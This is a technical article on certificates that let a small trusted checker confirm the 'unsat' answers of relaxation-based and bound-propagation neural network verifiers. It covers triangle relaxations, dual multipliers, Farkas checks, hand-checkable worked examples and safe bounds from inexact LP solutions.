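# Checkable witnesses for relaxation-based and bound-propagation neural network verifiers

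## What relaxation-based verifiers compute, and why their answers need evidence

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove, by computation, that a trained neural network satisfies a stated property for every input in a given set. Unlike testing, such a proof covers the infinitely many inputs that lie between the ones somebody tried. A verifier is a program that looks for such proofs. Many verifiers replace the network with a system of linear inequalities that every true behaviour of the network satisfies, compute a bound on the output of that simpler system, and answer "verified" if the bound is strong enough to prove the property. They do this in floating-point arithmetic, with large code bases, and usually output only the answer. A verifier could also export a witness (or certificate), which is data from which a second, much smaller program can establish the result again. This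 second program, called a checker, accepts or rejects the witness.

### The verification question

An instance of the problem consists of a network $f$, an input box $B$ that gives each input a lower and an upper limit, and a linear property of the output. The verifier has to decide whether

$$c^{\top} f(x) < t \quad \text{for every } x \in B,$$

where $c$ holds the coefficients of the property and $t$ is a threshold. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a long-standing test case, ACAS Xu. It comprises 45 networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to avoid collisions, each with five inputs, 300 neurons and five outputs, the smallest of which determines the advisory. The box is then a range of flight situations, and a property can rule out one of the advisories throughout that range. Robustness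 of an image classifier fits the same form. There $B$ contains every image whose pixels each differ from a given photograph by at most some $\varepsilon$, and each wrong class contributes one inequality, which keeps its score below that of the right class.

Verifiers usually treat the question as a search for a counterexample. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer), like most of the field, uses "sat" to mean that a counterexample exists and "unsat" to mean that none exists and the property therefore holds.

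Each layer of the network computes $z = Wa + b$ from the previous layer's values $a$, then applies an activation function to every entry of $z$. Each entry of $z$ is a neuron's pre-activation. The activation function here is the ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Every neuron therefore has two modes, and 300 neurons have up to $2^{300}$ combinations of modes. Without the ReLU, the whole network would be one linear map and verification would be trivial.

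A verifier cuts this number down by computing intermediate bounds first, that is, numbers $l \le z \le u$ for the pre-activation of each hidden neuron. If $l \ge 0$, the ReLU does nothing over the whole box; if $u \le 0$, its output is always 0. Only an unstable neuron, one with $l < 0 < u$, needs further thought. The cheapest source of such bounds is interval bound propagation, which pushes intervals through the network layer by layer. For $z = b + \sum_i w_i a_i$ with $a_i \in [l_i, u_i]$, the lower bound is

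$$b + \sum_{w_i > 0} w_i l_i + \sum_{w_i < 0} w_i u_i,$$

the upper bound exchanges $l_i$ and $u_i$, and the ReLU turns $[l, u]$ into $[\max(0,l), \max(0,u)]$.

### The triangle relaxation

An unstable ReLU $a = \max(0, z)$ has an exact description by linear inequalities and one switch variable $s$, which takes the value 0 or 1. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* uses this standard encoding:

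$$a \ge 0, \quad a \ge z, \quad a \le s\,u, \quad a \le z - l(1 - s).$$

With $s = 1$ the inequalities force $a = z$, and with $s = 0$ they force $a = 0$. The expensive part is the demand that $s$ be a whole number, because in the worst case a solver has to try the combinations. Suppose we drop that demand and let $s$ lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The third inequality then requires only $s \ge a/u$, and the fourth is loosest when $s$ is as small as possible, so we can put $s = a/u$ into it and rearrange. The switch disappears, and what remains is

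$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge z, \qquad a \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

In the $(z, a)$ plane, these inequalities enclose a triangle with corners $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. The ReLU's true behaviour is the bent line formed by two sides of the triangle. All other points in the triangle are false behaviours, which the inequalities allow but the network never produces. A system of linear inequalities like this, which allows everything the network does and some things it doesn't do, is called a linear relaxation. The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the bent line, so it is the tightest linear relaxation of a single ReLU with known $l$ and $u$.

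### A network small enough to check by hand

Take two inputs, $x_1 \in [-1, 1]$ and $x_2 \in [0, 1]$, and the network

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \quad z_2 = x_1 - x_2, \quad a_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1), \quad a_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2),$$
$$z_3 = a_1 + a_2 - 1, \quad a_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_3).$$

The claim to prove is $a_3 < 7/4$ on the whole box. If both hidden neurons of the first layer are active, then $a_1 + a_2 = 2x_1 \le 2$. If only one is active, the sum equals $z_1$ or $z_2$, again at most 2, and if neither is, it is 0. Hence $z_3$ never exceeds 1, and the claim holds because $a_3$ has a maximum of 1, reached along the edge $x_1 = 1$. This proof goes through every combination of modes, which is infeasible for a large network.

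Interval bound propagation gives the following.

| Quantity | Interval bounds | True range |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | $[-1, 2]$ | $[-1, 2]$ |
| $z_2$ | $[-2, 1]$ | $[-2, 1]$ |
| $z_3$ | $[-1, 2]$ | $[-1, 1]$ |
| $a_3$ | $[0, 2]$ | $[0, 1]$ |

All three ReLUs are unstable, and the bound $a_3 \le 2$ is too loose to prove the claim. The looseness comes from the bound on $z_3$. For $z_3$ to equal 2, $z_1$ would have to be 2 and $z_2$ would have to be 1, but the first requires $x_2 = 1$ and the second requires $x_2 = 0$. Interval bounds miss this conflict because they do not track that both neurons depend on the same input.

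The triangle relaxations keep that record, because they tie $a_1$ and $a_2$ to $z_1$ and $z_2$ and through them to the inputs:

$$a_1 \ge 0, \quad a_1 \ge z_1, \quad a_1 \le \tfrac{2}{3}(z_1 + 1),$$
$$a_2 \ge 0, \quad a_2 \ge z_2, \quad a_2 \le \tfrac{1}{3}(z_2 + 2).$$

The inequalities still admit false behaviours. At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ the network computes $a_1 = 2$ and $a_2 = 0$, but the inequalities allow any $a_2$ up to $2/3$, so $z_3$ can reach $5/3$ where its true value is 1. This is the highest value of $z_3$ they allow anywhere in the box, and since $5/3$ is less than $7/4$, the claim follows. A solver finds this maximum immediately, but it is harder to show someone who distrusts the solver that no higher value is possible.

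### Three ways to bound a relaxation

The most direct method is linear programming, which maximises a linear function under linear constraints. Each neuron becomes a variable, each layer a set of equations and each unstable ReLU a triangle, and a general-purpose solver finds the largest output that satisfies these constraints. This gives the best bound the relaxation permits, but the computation soon becomes impractical for large networks.

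Verifiers that use dual optimisation approach the same number from above. They attach a multiplier to each constraint, and every admissible choice of multipliers gives a valid upper bound, though it may be loose. The verifier improves the multipliers step by step and can stop as soon as the bound is tight enough to prove the property.

Bound propagation methods such as CROWN and DeepPoly keep only two lines for each unstable neuron. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle. The lower line can be any $\alpha z$ with $0 \le \alpha \le 1$, because $\alpha z$ never exceeds $\max(0, z)$. In backward substitution, the verifier starts from the output and replaces each neuron with one of its two lines, chosen by the sign of the neuron's coefficient, until only the inputs remain. The result is a linear function on a box, whose maximum is easy to compute. *Bound Propagation Approaches in Neural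 Network Verification*, an overview, treats CROWN and DeepPoly as basically the same method and gives their running time as quadratic in the number of layers, compared with linear for intervals. Almost all the computation is linear algebra, which suits graphics processors.

Most competitive verifiers use one of these methods inside a search. Where the relaxation is too loose, they split a neuron into its active and inactive cases and bound each case separately. Results from VNN-COMP, a competition held every year since 2020, show how much this adds. In 2026 the winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with splitting, received credit for 1,982 "unsat" answers in the main track. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant that uses bound propagation alone, received credit for 544.

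### Evidence for one answer only

A verifier that finds a counterexample can print it, and anyone can check it by running the network on it, as the VNN-COMP organisers do. If the verifier finds none, it prints "unsat", which, as Duong and colleagues wrote on a slide, "has no evidence".

Part of this has a theoretical reason. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-hard, and complexity theorists do not expect short proofs of "unsat" to exist for every instance of such a problem. But the proofs that verifiers actually find need not be that long. When a single relaxation proves the property, the verifier has done a modest amount of arithmetic, and a record of the decisive numbers is short. When the verifier has to split the problem into cases, the record grows with the number of cases. Evidence for the easier proofs is missing mostly because nobody requires it.

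SobolBox, one of the thirteen entrants in the 2026 competition, samples inputs, optimises from the most promising ones, and answers "unsat" if the outputs it has seen stay clear of a violation. Its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition credited it with 204 of them. Nearly all are probably right, but the only support for them is that tools with sound methods reached the same verdicts on much the same benchmarks.

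Agreement between verifiers is not always available as evidence. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, a tool named ACT received credit for 200 proofs out of 200, while the overall winner managed 123 and no entrant found a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) notes that in 2023 the verifier Marabou also reported 100% of this benchmark as verified, and that the result later turned out to be unsound because of trouble with an external solver. ACT may simply be good at these networks, but an "unsat" answer alone doesn't distinguish that from an unsound result.

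### Grounds for doubt

The theory behind these verifiers is sound, but their implementations may have bugs. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* puts α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, two of the leading tools, at about 20,000 lines of code each, much of it intricate optimisation. A sign error in a rarely used branch can produce a bound that is too tight to be valid, which is easy to mistake for a good result.

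Verifiers sometimes give wrong answers, even under a scoring rule that should discourage them. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, yet eight of the thirteen tools incurred penalties in 2026. The penalty totals combine false "unsat" answers with missing or invalid counterexamples, so they don't show how many "unsat" answers were false. Agate had by far the most penalties, 955, and was affected by a late bug in the code that writes counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, and α,β-CROWN had one.

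That one came from a benchmark designed to expose such mistakes. When one verifier reports a proof and no other tool can find a counterexample, there is usually no way to tell whether the proof is correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained networks with known counterexamples. One part of their training objective makes the network misclassify a chosen point by a small margin; the other trains it to resist attacks everywhere else, so that the quick searches verifiers run first find nothing. They planted 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks, which exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. The α,β-CROWN team then proposed a version for the competition. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every instance in that year's version had a counterexample, so any "unsat" answer probably indicated a bug. Such tests can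 reveal bugs in a verifier but can't establish that its next answer on a different network is correct.

Agreement between tools is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they share code. Both α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple build on auto_LiRPA, a library for bound propagation. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tested that library on input regions shrunk to a single point, where a lower bound on the classifier's margin should equal the margin itself. In the library's forward mode, 23 bounds exceeded the margin, so they were not valid lower bounds. The other modes passed.

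Floating-point error can make a verifier wrong even when its code has no bugs. The relaxation of $a_1$ in the example has the upper line $\tfrac{2}{3} z_1 + \tfrac{2}{3}$, and no binary floating-point number equals $2/3$. The nearest one in double precision is slightly too small. At $z_1 = 2$ the stored line therefore passes about $10^{-16}$ below the true value $a_1 = 2$, so the relaxation excludes a value that the network can produce. The claim in the example still holds because its margin of $1/12$ is much larger than the error. In a large network run in single precision on a graphics processor, each operation can be off by nearly one part in ten million, sums run over thousands of terms, and the bound that decides the property may clear the threshold by very little. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, is sound in floating point according to its developers, but they guarantee this only for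 runs on ordinary processors. An attacker can also build networks that exploit floating-point errors.

### Untrusted producer, trusted checker

One remedy would be to prove the verifier itself correct. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues consider this close to infeasible for a mature tool, because such a tool is a complex library that runs on several platforms and keeps changing. Writing a new verifier inside a proof assistant is more promising. *TorchLean* (2026) implements interval and CROWN-style propagation in Lean, with a sound core for the intervals. However, this provides no evidence for the answers of the fast verifiers people already use.

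The other remedy is older and comes from solvers for logical formulas, whose developers faced the same problem. These solvers write out a proof for each answer, and a separate program checks it, so users do not have to trust the solver. For neural networks, the verifier is the untrusted producer and can use any heuristic, precision or hardware. It exports a witness, such as the multipliers of a linear program or the slopes of the lines in a backward substitution. A trusted checker reads the network and the property from their original files, never from the witness. It recomputes the bound that the witness implies and accepts only if this bound proves the property. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) calls for such witnesses to be small, explicit and machine-checkable.

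If the verifier has a bug or a rounding error, the worst outcome is that the checker rejects its witness. The user then loses a proof of a property that may well be true, but no false property is accepted. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted witness to prove the property. It still includes the checker, its arithmetic, the code that reads the files, the underlying machine, and the theorem that connects the checked numbers to the network, but it no longer includes the verifier's 20,000 lines of code. Desmartin and colleagues also require a formal proof that the checker is correct, which is realistic only because the checker is small.

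With a checkable witness, it also no longer matters who or what wrote the verifier. A Stony Brook University team had Claude Code, an AI programming agent, write Vibecheck over two months, and the tool placed second in the 2026 competition. It received no penalties, while the winner received one. This is encouraging, but it doesn't confirm any individual answer among the tool's 1,947 "unsat" results. If each came with a witness, people could rely on the answer without reading the code.

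## How a dual solution proves a bound on a network

The simplest witness is a list of numbers, one for each inequality in the relaxation. Multiplying each inequality by its number and adding the results gives the bound the verifier reported. A checker can confirm this with basic algebra.

### Adding up inequalities

Let $v$ be the vector of all quantities in the relaxed network, which for the example network is $v = (x_1, x_2, z_1, z_2, a_1, a_2, z_3, a_3)$. Each constraint can be written as an inequality with the variables on the left, a constant on the right, and $\le$ between them. An equation such as $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ becomes two inequalities, $z_1 - x_1 - x_2 \le 0$ and $-z_1 + x_1 + x_2 \le 0$. The relaxation is then a system $Av \le b$, with one row of $A$ and one entry of $b$ per inequality. The example has 19 rows: four for the input box, six for the three layer equations, and three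 for each of the three triangles. The goal is an upper bound on $c^{\top}v$, where $c$ is chosen so that $c^{\top}v = a_3$.

An inequality stays true when we multiply both sides by a non-negative number, and the sum of true inequalities is true. So take any vector $y \ge 0$ with one multiplier per row. Every $v$ with $Av \le b$ then satisfies $y^{\top}Av \le y^{\top}b$. If the multipliers also satisfy $y^{\top}A = c^{\top}$, the left side is $c^{\top}v$, and therefore

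$$c^{\top}v \le y^{\top}b.$$

This fact is weak duality, and such a $y$ is a feasible dual solution. The bound holds at every point of the relaxation, so it holds for every true behaviour of the network. Finding the $y$ with the smallest $y^{\top}b$ is also a linear program, the dual of the original.

Strong duality guarantees that the search can succeed. If the original program has a finite maximum, some feasible $y$ gives exactly that maximum, and if $A$, $b$ and $c$ are rational, $y$ can be rational too. Every bound that the relaxation implies therefore has a witness in exact fractions, and the checker can verify it without relying on strong duality.

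### Two exact checks

Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, states the check in two forms ("PWL" stands for piecewise linear). The entailment check establishes that $Av \le b$ implies $c^{\top}v \le t$. It accepts a vector $y$ without negative entries if

$$y^{\top}A = c^{\top} \qquad \text{and} \qquad y^{\top}b \le t.$$

The Farkas check establishes that no $v$ satisfies $Av \le b$ at all. It accepts $y$ if

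$$y \ge 0, \qquad y^{\top}A = 0, \qquad y^{\top}b < 0.$$

If some $v$ satisfied the system, then $0 = y^{\top}Av \le y^{\top}b < 0$, which is impossible. To prove a property this way, the verifier adds its negation as one more row and shows that the enlarged system has no solution. Marabou exports its proofs in this form.

The two checks differ at the boundary. The negation of $c^{\top}v < t$ is $c^{\top}v \ge t$, which can be written as a row of the linear system. The negation of $c^{\top}v \le t$ is a strict inequality, which can't. This problem appears in the worked example of a companion paper, Gokavarapu's *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025). The claim is that an output is at most 1, but the Farkas vector refutes only outputs of 11/10 or more, so it doesn't rule out outputs above 1 but below 11/10. An entailment witness proves the claim itself.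 For the strict properties used here, the entailment check has to require $y^{\top}b < t$.

Both checks are cheap. The checker tests the signs in $y$, then goes once through the nonzero entries of $A$, multiplying each by its row's multiplier and adding the product to a running total for its column. One more pass gives $y^{\top}b$. Most of the nonzero entries are weights of the network, so the number of multiplications is close to that of running the network on a single input. (In practice a checker stores each equation once and gives it one multiplier of either sign, instead of using two rows.)

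The companion paper says the running time is linear in the number of nonzeros and in the length of the fractions, but its proof counts arithmetic operations. When the denominators share few factors, the running totals can grow much longer than the input numbers, so the running time is strictly linear only if the denominators combine without this growth.

### The example in exact fractions

Take $z_3 \in [-1, 5/3]$ as given; this interval needs a proof of its own. The upper edge of the third triangle is then $a_3 \le \tfrac58(z_3 + 1)$, and working back to the inputs gives

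$$a_3 \le \tfrac58(a_1 + a_2) \le \tfrac{5}{12}z_1 + \tfrac{5}{24}z_2 + \tfrac56 = \tfrac58 x_1 + \tfrac{5}{24}x_2 + \tfrac56 \le \tfrac53.$$

Each step uses certain rows of $Av \le b$, and the coefficients in the chain supply the multipliers.

| Row | Multiplier | Row times multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| $a_3 - \tfrac58 z_3 \le \tfrac58$ | $1$ | $a_3 - \tfrac58 z_3 \le \tfrac58$ |
| $z_3 - a_1 - a_2 \le -1$ | $\tfrac58$ | $\tfrac58 z_3 - \tfrac58 a_1 - \tfrac58 a_2 \le -\tfrac58$ |
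| $a_1 - \tfrac23 z_1 \le \tfrac23$ | $\tfrac58$ | $\tfrac58 a_1 - \tfrac{5}{12} z_1 \le \tfrac{5}{12}$ |
| $a_2 - \tfrac13 z_2 \le \tfrac23$ | $\tfrac58$ | $\tfrac58 a_2 - \tfrac{5}{24} z_2 \le \tfrac{5}{12}$ |
| $z_1 - x_1 - x_2 \le 0$ | $\tfrac{5}{12}$ | $\tfrac{5}{12} z_1 - \tfrac{5}{12} x_1 - \tfrac{5}{12} x_2 \le 0$ |
| $z_2 - x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ | $\tfrac{5}{24}$ | $\tfrac{5}{24} z_2 - \tfrac{5}{24} x_1 + \tfrac{5}{24} x_2 \le 0$ |
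| $x_1 \le 1$ | $\tfrac58$ | $\tfrac58 x_1 \le \tfrac58$ |
| $x_2 \le 1$ | $\tfrac{5}{24}$ | $\tfrac{5}{24} x_2 \le \tfrac{5}{24}$ |
| Sum | | $a_3 \le \tfrac53$ |

The other eleven rows have multiplier 0. When the right-hand column is summed, the terms in $x_1$ are $-\tfrac{5}{12} - \tfrac{5}{24} + \tfrac58 = 0$, those in $x_2$ are $-\tfrac{5}{12} + \tfrac{5}{24} + \tfrac{5}{24} = 0$, and $z_1$, $z_2$, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $z_3$ each appear twice with opposite signs and cancel, so $a_3$ is the only variable left. The constants add up to $\tfrac58 - \tfrac58 + \tfrac{5}{12} + \tfrac{5}{12} + \tfrac58 + \tfrac{5}{24} = \tfrac53$. Since $5/3$ is less than $7/4$, the eight fractions prove the claim, given the interval for $z_3$.

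These multipliers become a Farkas vector when we add the row $-a_3 \le -\tfrac74$, the negation of the claim, with multiplier 1. The left side then cancels, and the right side is $\tfrac53 - \tfrac74 = -\tfrac{1}{12}$. A Farkas vector remains valid when scaled by a positive number, so a verifier can clear the denominators and store whole numbers. Multiplying by 24 here gives 24, 15, 15, 15, 10, 5, 15, 5 and 24, with $-2$ on the right. An entailment witness can be scaled this way only if the target is scaled with it, because $y^{\top}A$ has to equal $c^{\top}$ exactly.

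The checker accepts a witness only if the equality holds exactly. If a faulty verifier exported $5/12$ as the multiplier of $x_1 \le 1$, a term $-\tfrac{5}{24}x_1$ would remain and the checker would reject the witness. It would also reject the correct witness after rounding to double precision, because $5/12$ has no finite binary form. Solvers routinely produce inexact multipliers, so a practical checker needs a way to use them, which the next section covers.

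Exact checking also catches human errors. A worked example in Gokavarapu's first paper has two inputs in $[0,1]$ and two neurons $a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - \tfrac34)$. The triangle relaxations give $a_i \le \tfrac14 x_i$, and the paper gives the multipliers $(0, 0, 1, 1, 1)$ to refute $a_1 + a_2 \ge \tfrac{7}{12}$. These fail the paper's own Farkas check because they leave $-\tfrac14$ in the columns of both inputs. The two zeros, which multiply the rows $x_1 \le 1$ and $x_2 \le 1$, should be $\tfrac14$. The weighted rows then sum to the contradiction $0 \le -\tfrac{1}{12}$.

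### Building larger proofs from certificates

Gokavarapu's two papers from December 2025 use these checks as the basic steps of a proof system. The first paper proposes that a verifier attach a certificate to every inequality it derives along the way, as well as to its final answer. It claims no novelty for the relaxation or for duality. As an example of an intermediate certificate, suppose a neuron has pre-activation $z = -2x - \tfrac15$ with $x \in [0,1]$. The multipliers 2 and 1, applied to $-x \le 0$ and $z + 2x \le -\tfrac15$, prove $z \le -\tfrac15$. The neuron is therefore always inactive, and later steps can replace its output with 0.

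The paper also shows that if a system with $d$ variables has no solution, some Farkas vector with at most $d + 1$ nonzero multipliers proves it. The example above reaches this limit, with eight variables and nine multipliers. The result shortens certificates modestly for a plain triangle relaxation, which has only a few rows per variable. It is more useful when a verifier has added thousands of extra inequalities.

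The companion paper adds rules for combining certificates from different parts of the input box. If one certificate proves that an output is at most $\beta_1$ on one half of the box, and another proves that it is at most $\beta_2$ on the other half, then the output is at most $\max(\beta_1, \beta_2)$ on the whole box. Similarly, certificates that prove a property on every piece of a partition together prove it on the whole box.

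Neither paper reports experiments. The companion paper proposes benchmarks and measurements for a future evaluation but includes no software or data. The soundness proofs are short and correct, and the worked examples are small enough to check by hand. Neither paper establishes how large the certificates would be for a real network or how long a verifier would take to produce them.

### Multipliers need not be optimal

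Verifiers computed dual solutions for years before anyone proposed exporting them. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) wanted to train classifiers with provable robustness. This requires a bound for every training image and every wrong class. Solving a linear program for each bound would take far too long, so they looked for multipliers they could write down directly.

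Consider an unstable neuron with bounds $l < 0 < u$, and let $s = u/(u-l)$ be the slope of the triangle's upper edge. Suppose the rows for the later layers have already produced a bound in which $a$ has the coefficient $g$. Give the upper edge the multiplier $\lambda$, the row $-a \le 0$ the multiplier $\mu$, and the row $z - a \le 0$ the multiplier $\tau$. For $a$ to cancel, and for the bound to continue with some coefficient $\nu$ on $z$, they must satisfy

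$$\lambda - \mu - \tau = g, \qquad \nu = s\lambda - \tau.$$

If $g$ is positive, $\lambda = g$ and $\tau = \mu = 0$. If $g$ is negative, $\lambda = 0$ and the two lower edges share $|g|$, with $\tau = \alpha|g|$ and $\mu = (1-\alpha)|g|$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. No multiplier is negative, so every choice of $\alpha$ gives a valid bound. Wong and Kolter's derivation misprints $\tau$ as $\mu$ in the second equation, but their final formula is right. A single backward pass through the network computes all the multipliers. Wong and Kolter fixed $\alpha = s$ for simplicity and still trained a classifier of handwritten digits with a guaranteed test error below 5.8% when every pixel may change by up to 0.1.

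Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, start from the network's exact equations instead of the triangles. They attach a multiplier to each equation and add the results to the objective. For the example, the expression to maximise is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{ReLU}(z_3) &- p\,(z_3 - a_1 - a_2 + 1) \\ &- q_1(a_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)) - q_2(a_2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)) \\ &- r_1(z_1 - x_1 - x_2) - r_2(z_2 - x_1 + x_2).\end{aligned}$$

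Every bracket is 0 for true behaviours of the network, so the multipliers can take any value, positive or negative, without changing the value of the expression. Ignoring the equations and letting each variable range over its own interval can only raise the maximum, so the new maximum is an upper bound on $a_3$. It is easy to compute because the expression splits into separate terms for each variable. The term for an input or an $a$ reaches its maximum at one end of the variable's interval, and the term for a $z$ reaches its maximum at $l$, $u$ or 0.

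A crude guess is $p = q_1 = q_2 = \tfrac12$ and $r_1 = r_2 = \tfrac14$. The terms in $z_3$ then contribute at most $\tfrac56$, the constant contributes $-\tfrac12$, $z_1$ and $z_2$ contribute at most $\tfrac12$ each, and the inputs together contribute at most $\tfrac12$. This gives $a_3 \le \tfrac{11}{6}$, which is true but too weak to prove $a_3 < \tfrac74$. Using $p = q_1 = q_2 = \tfrac58$, $r_1 = \tfrac{5}{12}$ and $r_2 = \tfrac{5}{24}$ instead gives the bound $\tfrac53$ again. Every set of multipliers in between also gives a valid bound, so stopping the optimiser early may prevent the verifier from proving a property but can't produce a false proof.

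Dvijotham and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks, starting from the exact equations gives no better bounds than starting from the triangle relaxation. Each neuron's term is linear in the pair $(z, \mathrm{ReLU}(z))$. A linear function on a triangle reaches its maximum at a corner, and all three corners of the triangle relaxation lie on the ReLU's graph. Replacing the graph with the triangle therefore leaves the maximum unchanged, and the best multipliers give exactly the optimum of the linear program.

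Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) extend this result to other activation functions in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They also used more than 22 CPU-years to measure how much looser the bounds are in practice when the multipliers are computed quickly rather than optimally. One of their digit classifiers had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and was trained on adversarial examples. With pixel changes of up to 0.1, Wong and Kolter's multipliers left 71.34% of the test images without a guarantee of correct classification. Solving every linear program exactly, including those for the neuron bounds, reduced this to 61.59%. An exact method with a time limit of one hour left 34.37%. Better multipliers help, but for this network the triangle relaxation itself causes more of the gap to the exact method. A tighter relaxation, such as the one in *The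 Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), would change the rows of $A$ but not the check.

### Backward substitution gives a dual solution

CROWN-style verifiers compute dual multipliers implicitly during backward substitution. If $g$ is positive, substitution replaces $a$ in a term $g\,a$ with the triangle's upper edge, which adds $g$ times that row. If $g$ is negative, it uses the lower line $a \ge \alpha z$, which is the sum of $\alpha$ times $a \ge z$ and $1 - \alpha$ times $a \ge 0$. Those two rows therefore receive the multipliers $\alpha|g|$ and $(1-\alpha)|g|$, exactly as in Wong and Kolter's backward pass. Replacing $z$ with its layer equation adds a multiple of that equation, and maximizing over the box adds multiples of the box's rows. Every variable cancels in the process, so $y^{\top}A = c^{\top}$ holds by construction.

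All coefficients in the worked example were positive, so it never used a lower line. Bounding $a_1 - a_2$ does:

$$a_1 - a_2 \le \tfrac23(z_1 + 1) - \alpha z_2 = \left(\tfrac23 - \alpha\right)x_1 + \left(\tfrac23 + \alpha\right)x_2 + \tfrac23.$$

For any $\alpha$ up to $\tfrac23$ the maximum over the box is 2, which is the true maximum. For $\alpha = 1$ it is $\tfrac83$, a valid but looser bound.

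Salman and colleagues show that several published methods differ only in this slope. Fast-Lin sets $\alpha = s$, and its successor CROWN chooses $\alpha$ separately for each neuron to keep the line close to the ReLU. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), which introduced CROWN, already treats Fast-Lin as a special case.

Backward substitution gives only some of the dual solutions, because a general $y$ may use the upper edge and a lower edge of the same triangle together. In the example, adding $\tfrac83$ times $a_3 - \tfrac58 z_3 \le \tfrac58$ to $\tfrac53$ times $z_3 - a_3 \le 0$ also gives $a_3 \le \tfrac53$, with only two multipliers. This shorter witness only restates the assumption $z_3 \le \tfrac53$.

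Using both edges can also give a better bound. Suppose the verifier had established the true range $z_3 \in [-1, 1]$. The upper edge would then be $a_3 \le \tfrac12(z_3 + 1)$, and backward substitution to the inputs would give $a_3 \le \tfrac43$ for every choice of slopes, while a dual solution that uses both edges gives $a_3 \le 1$. An upper and a lower edge are both tight at two corners of the triangle, but Wong and Kolter's derivation assumes they can't be, so it omits dual solutions that use both. Their bound is still valid, but it can be looser than the linear program's.

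Apart from such cases, the three kinds of verifier can export the same proof, but they leave different amounts for the checker to compute. A linear programming solver supplies $y$ in full. A dual optimiser such as Dvijotham and colleagues' supplies one signed number per equation, and the checker computes the maximum for each variable. A CROWN-style verifier needs to supply only the slopes $\alpha$ of the lower lines it used, because the checker can repeat the backward pass to recover every other multiplier. In each case the checker also needs the intermediate bounds that define the triangles, and a justification for them.

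## Safe bounds from approximate linear programming solutions

Linear programming solvers rarely return multipliers that pass an exact check, because they compute in floating point and stop once all violations fall below a tolerance. The default tolerance is $10^{-9}$ in lp_solve and $10^{-6}$ in SCIP, two open-source solvers. A multiplier that should be 0 may come out as $-10^{-12}$, and a column that should cancel may keep a residual of $10^{-10}$.

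The checker cannot soundly ignore small residuals, because a residual of $10^{-10}$ can change the bound by 100 when it multiplies a variable that can reach $10^{12}$. But the checker can calculate the largest error the residuals could cause and subtract it from the bound. The result is a safe bound, which holds whatever rounding errors the solver made. Arnold Neumaier and Oleg Shcherbina published this correction in 2004. *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming* (Steffy and Wolter, 2011) mentions that Concorde, a program for the travelling salesman problem, uses the same idea in the special case where every variable lies between 0 and 1.

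### Deriving the correction

The usual statement is for minimisation. Consider the problem of minimising $c^{\top}x$ subject to $Ax \ge b$ and $l \le x \le u$, and suppose a solver has returned approximate multipliers for the rows of $A$. The checker first replaces every negative multiplier with 0 and calls the result $y$. Then it computes the residual

$$r = c - A^{\top}y.$$

For every $x$ that satisfies the constraints,

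$$c^{\top}x = y^{\top}Ax + r^{\top}x \;\ge\; y^{\top}b + r^{\top}x \;\ge\; y^{\top}b + \sum_i \min(r_i l_i,\; r_i u_i).$$

The equality is the definition of $r$. The next step uses $y \ge 0$ and $Ax \ge b$, and the last uses the fact that $r_i x_i$ is smallest at one end of the interval $[l_i, u_i]$. The expression on the right is the safe bound. If the checker sets a multiplier to 0, it has to do so before computing the residual, because the residual depends on the multipliers.

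Steffy and Wolter describe the same calculation as a repair of the witness. The bounds $x_i \ge l_i$ and $x_i \le u_i$ are also constraints with multipliers. If $r_i$ is positive, raising the multiplier of $x_i \ge l_i$ by $r_i$ makes the column cancel exactly; if $r_i$ is negative, raising the multiplier of $x_i \le u_i$ by $|r_i|$ does the same. The result is an ordinary exact dual solution, so the correction needs only weak duality. They call this the primal-bound-shift method, which is called bound shift in the literature on SCIP.

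The correction needs finite bounds on the variables. If $x_i$ has no upper limit and $r_i = -10^{-12}$, then the minimum of $r_i x_i$ is minus infinity, and so is the safe bound. *Making Rigorous Linear Programming Practical for Program Analysis* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three non-negative variables with no upper limits. The optimum is about 6.0417, but the correction returns minus infinity.

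A network relaxation doesn't have this difficulty, because the input box and the intermediate bounds limit every variable. These bounds must themselves be valid, which needs a separate proof. The correction loosens the computed bound by at most the sum of $|r_i|$ times the largest absolute value that $x_i$ can take. With 10,000 variables between $-10$ and 10 and residuals of $10^{-9}$, the loss is at most $10^{-4}$. With residuals of $10^{-6}$, the loss can reach 0.1, which may be more than the margin by which the property holds.

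### The example with four decimal places

Upper bounds work the same way with the directions reversed. If $Av \le b$ and $y \ge 0$, then

$$c^{\top}v \le y^{\top}b + \sum_i \max(r_i l_i,\; r_i u_i), \qquad r = c - A^{\top}y.$$

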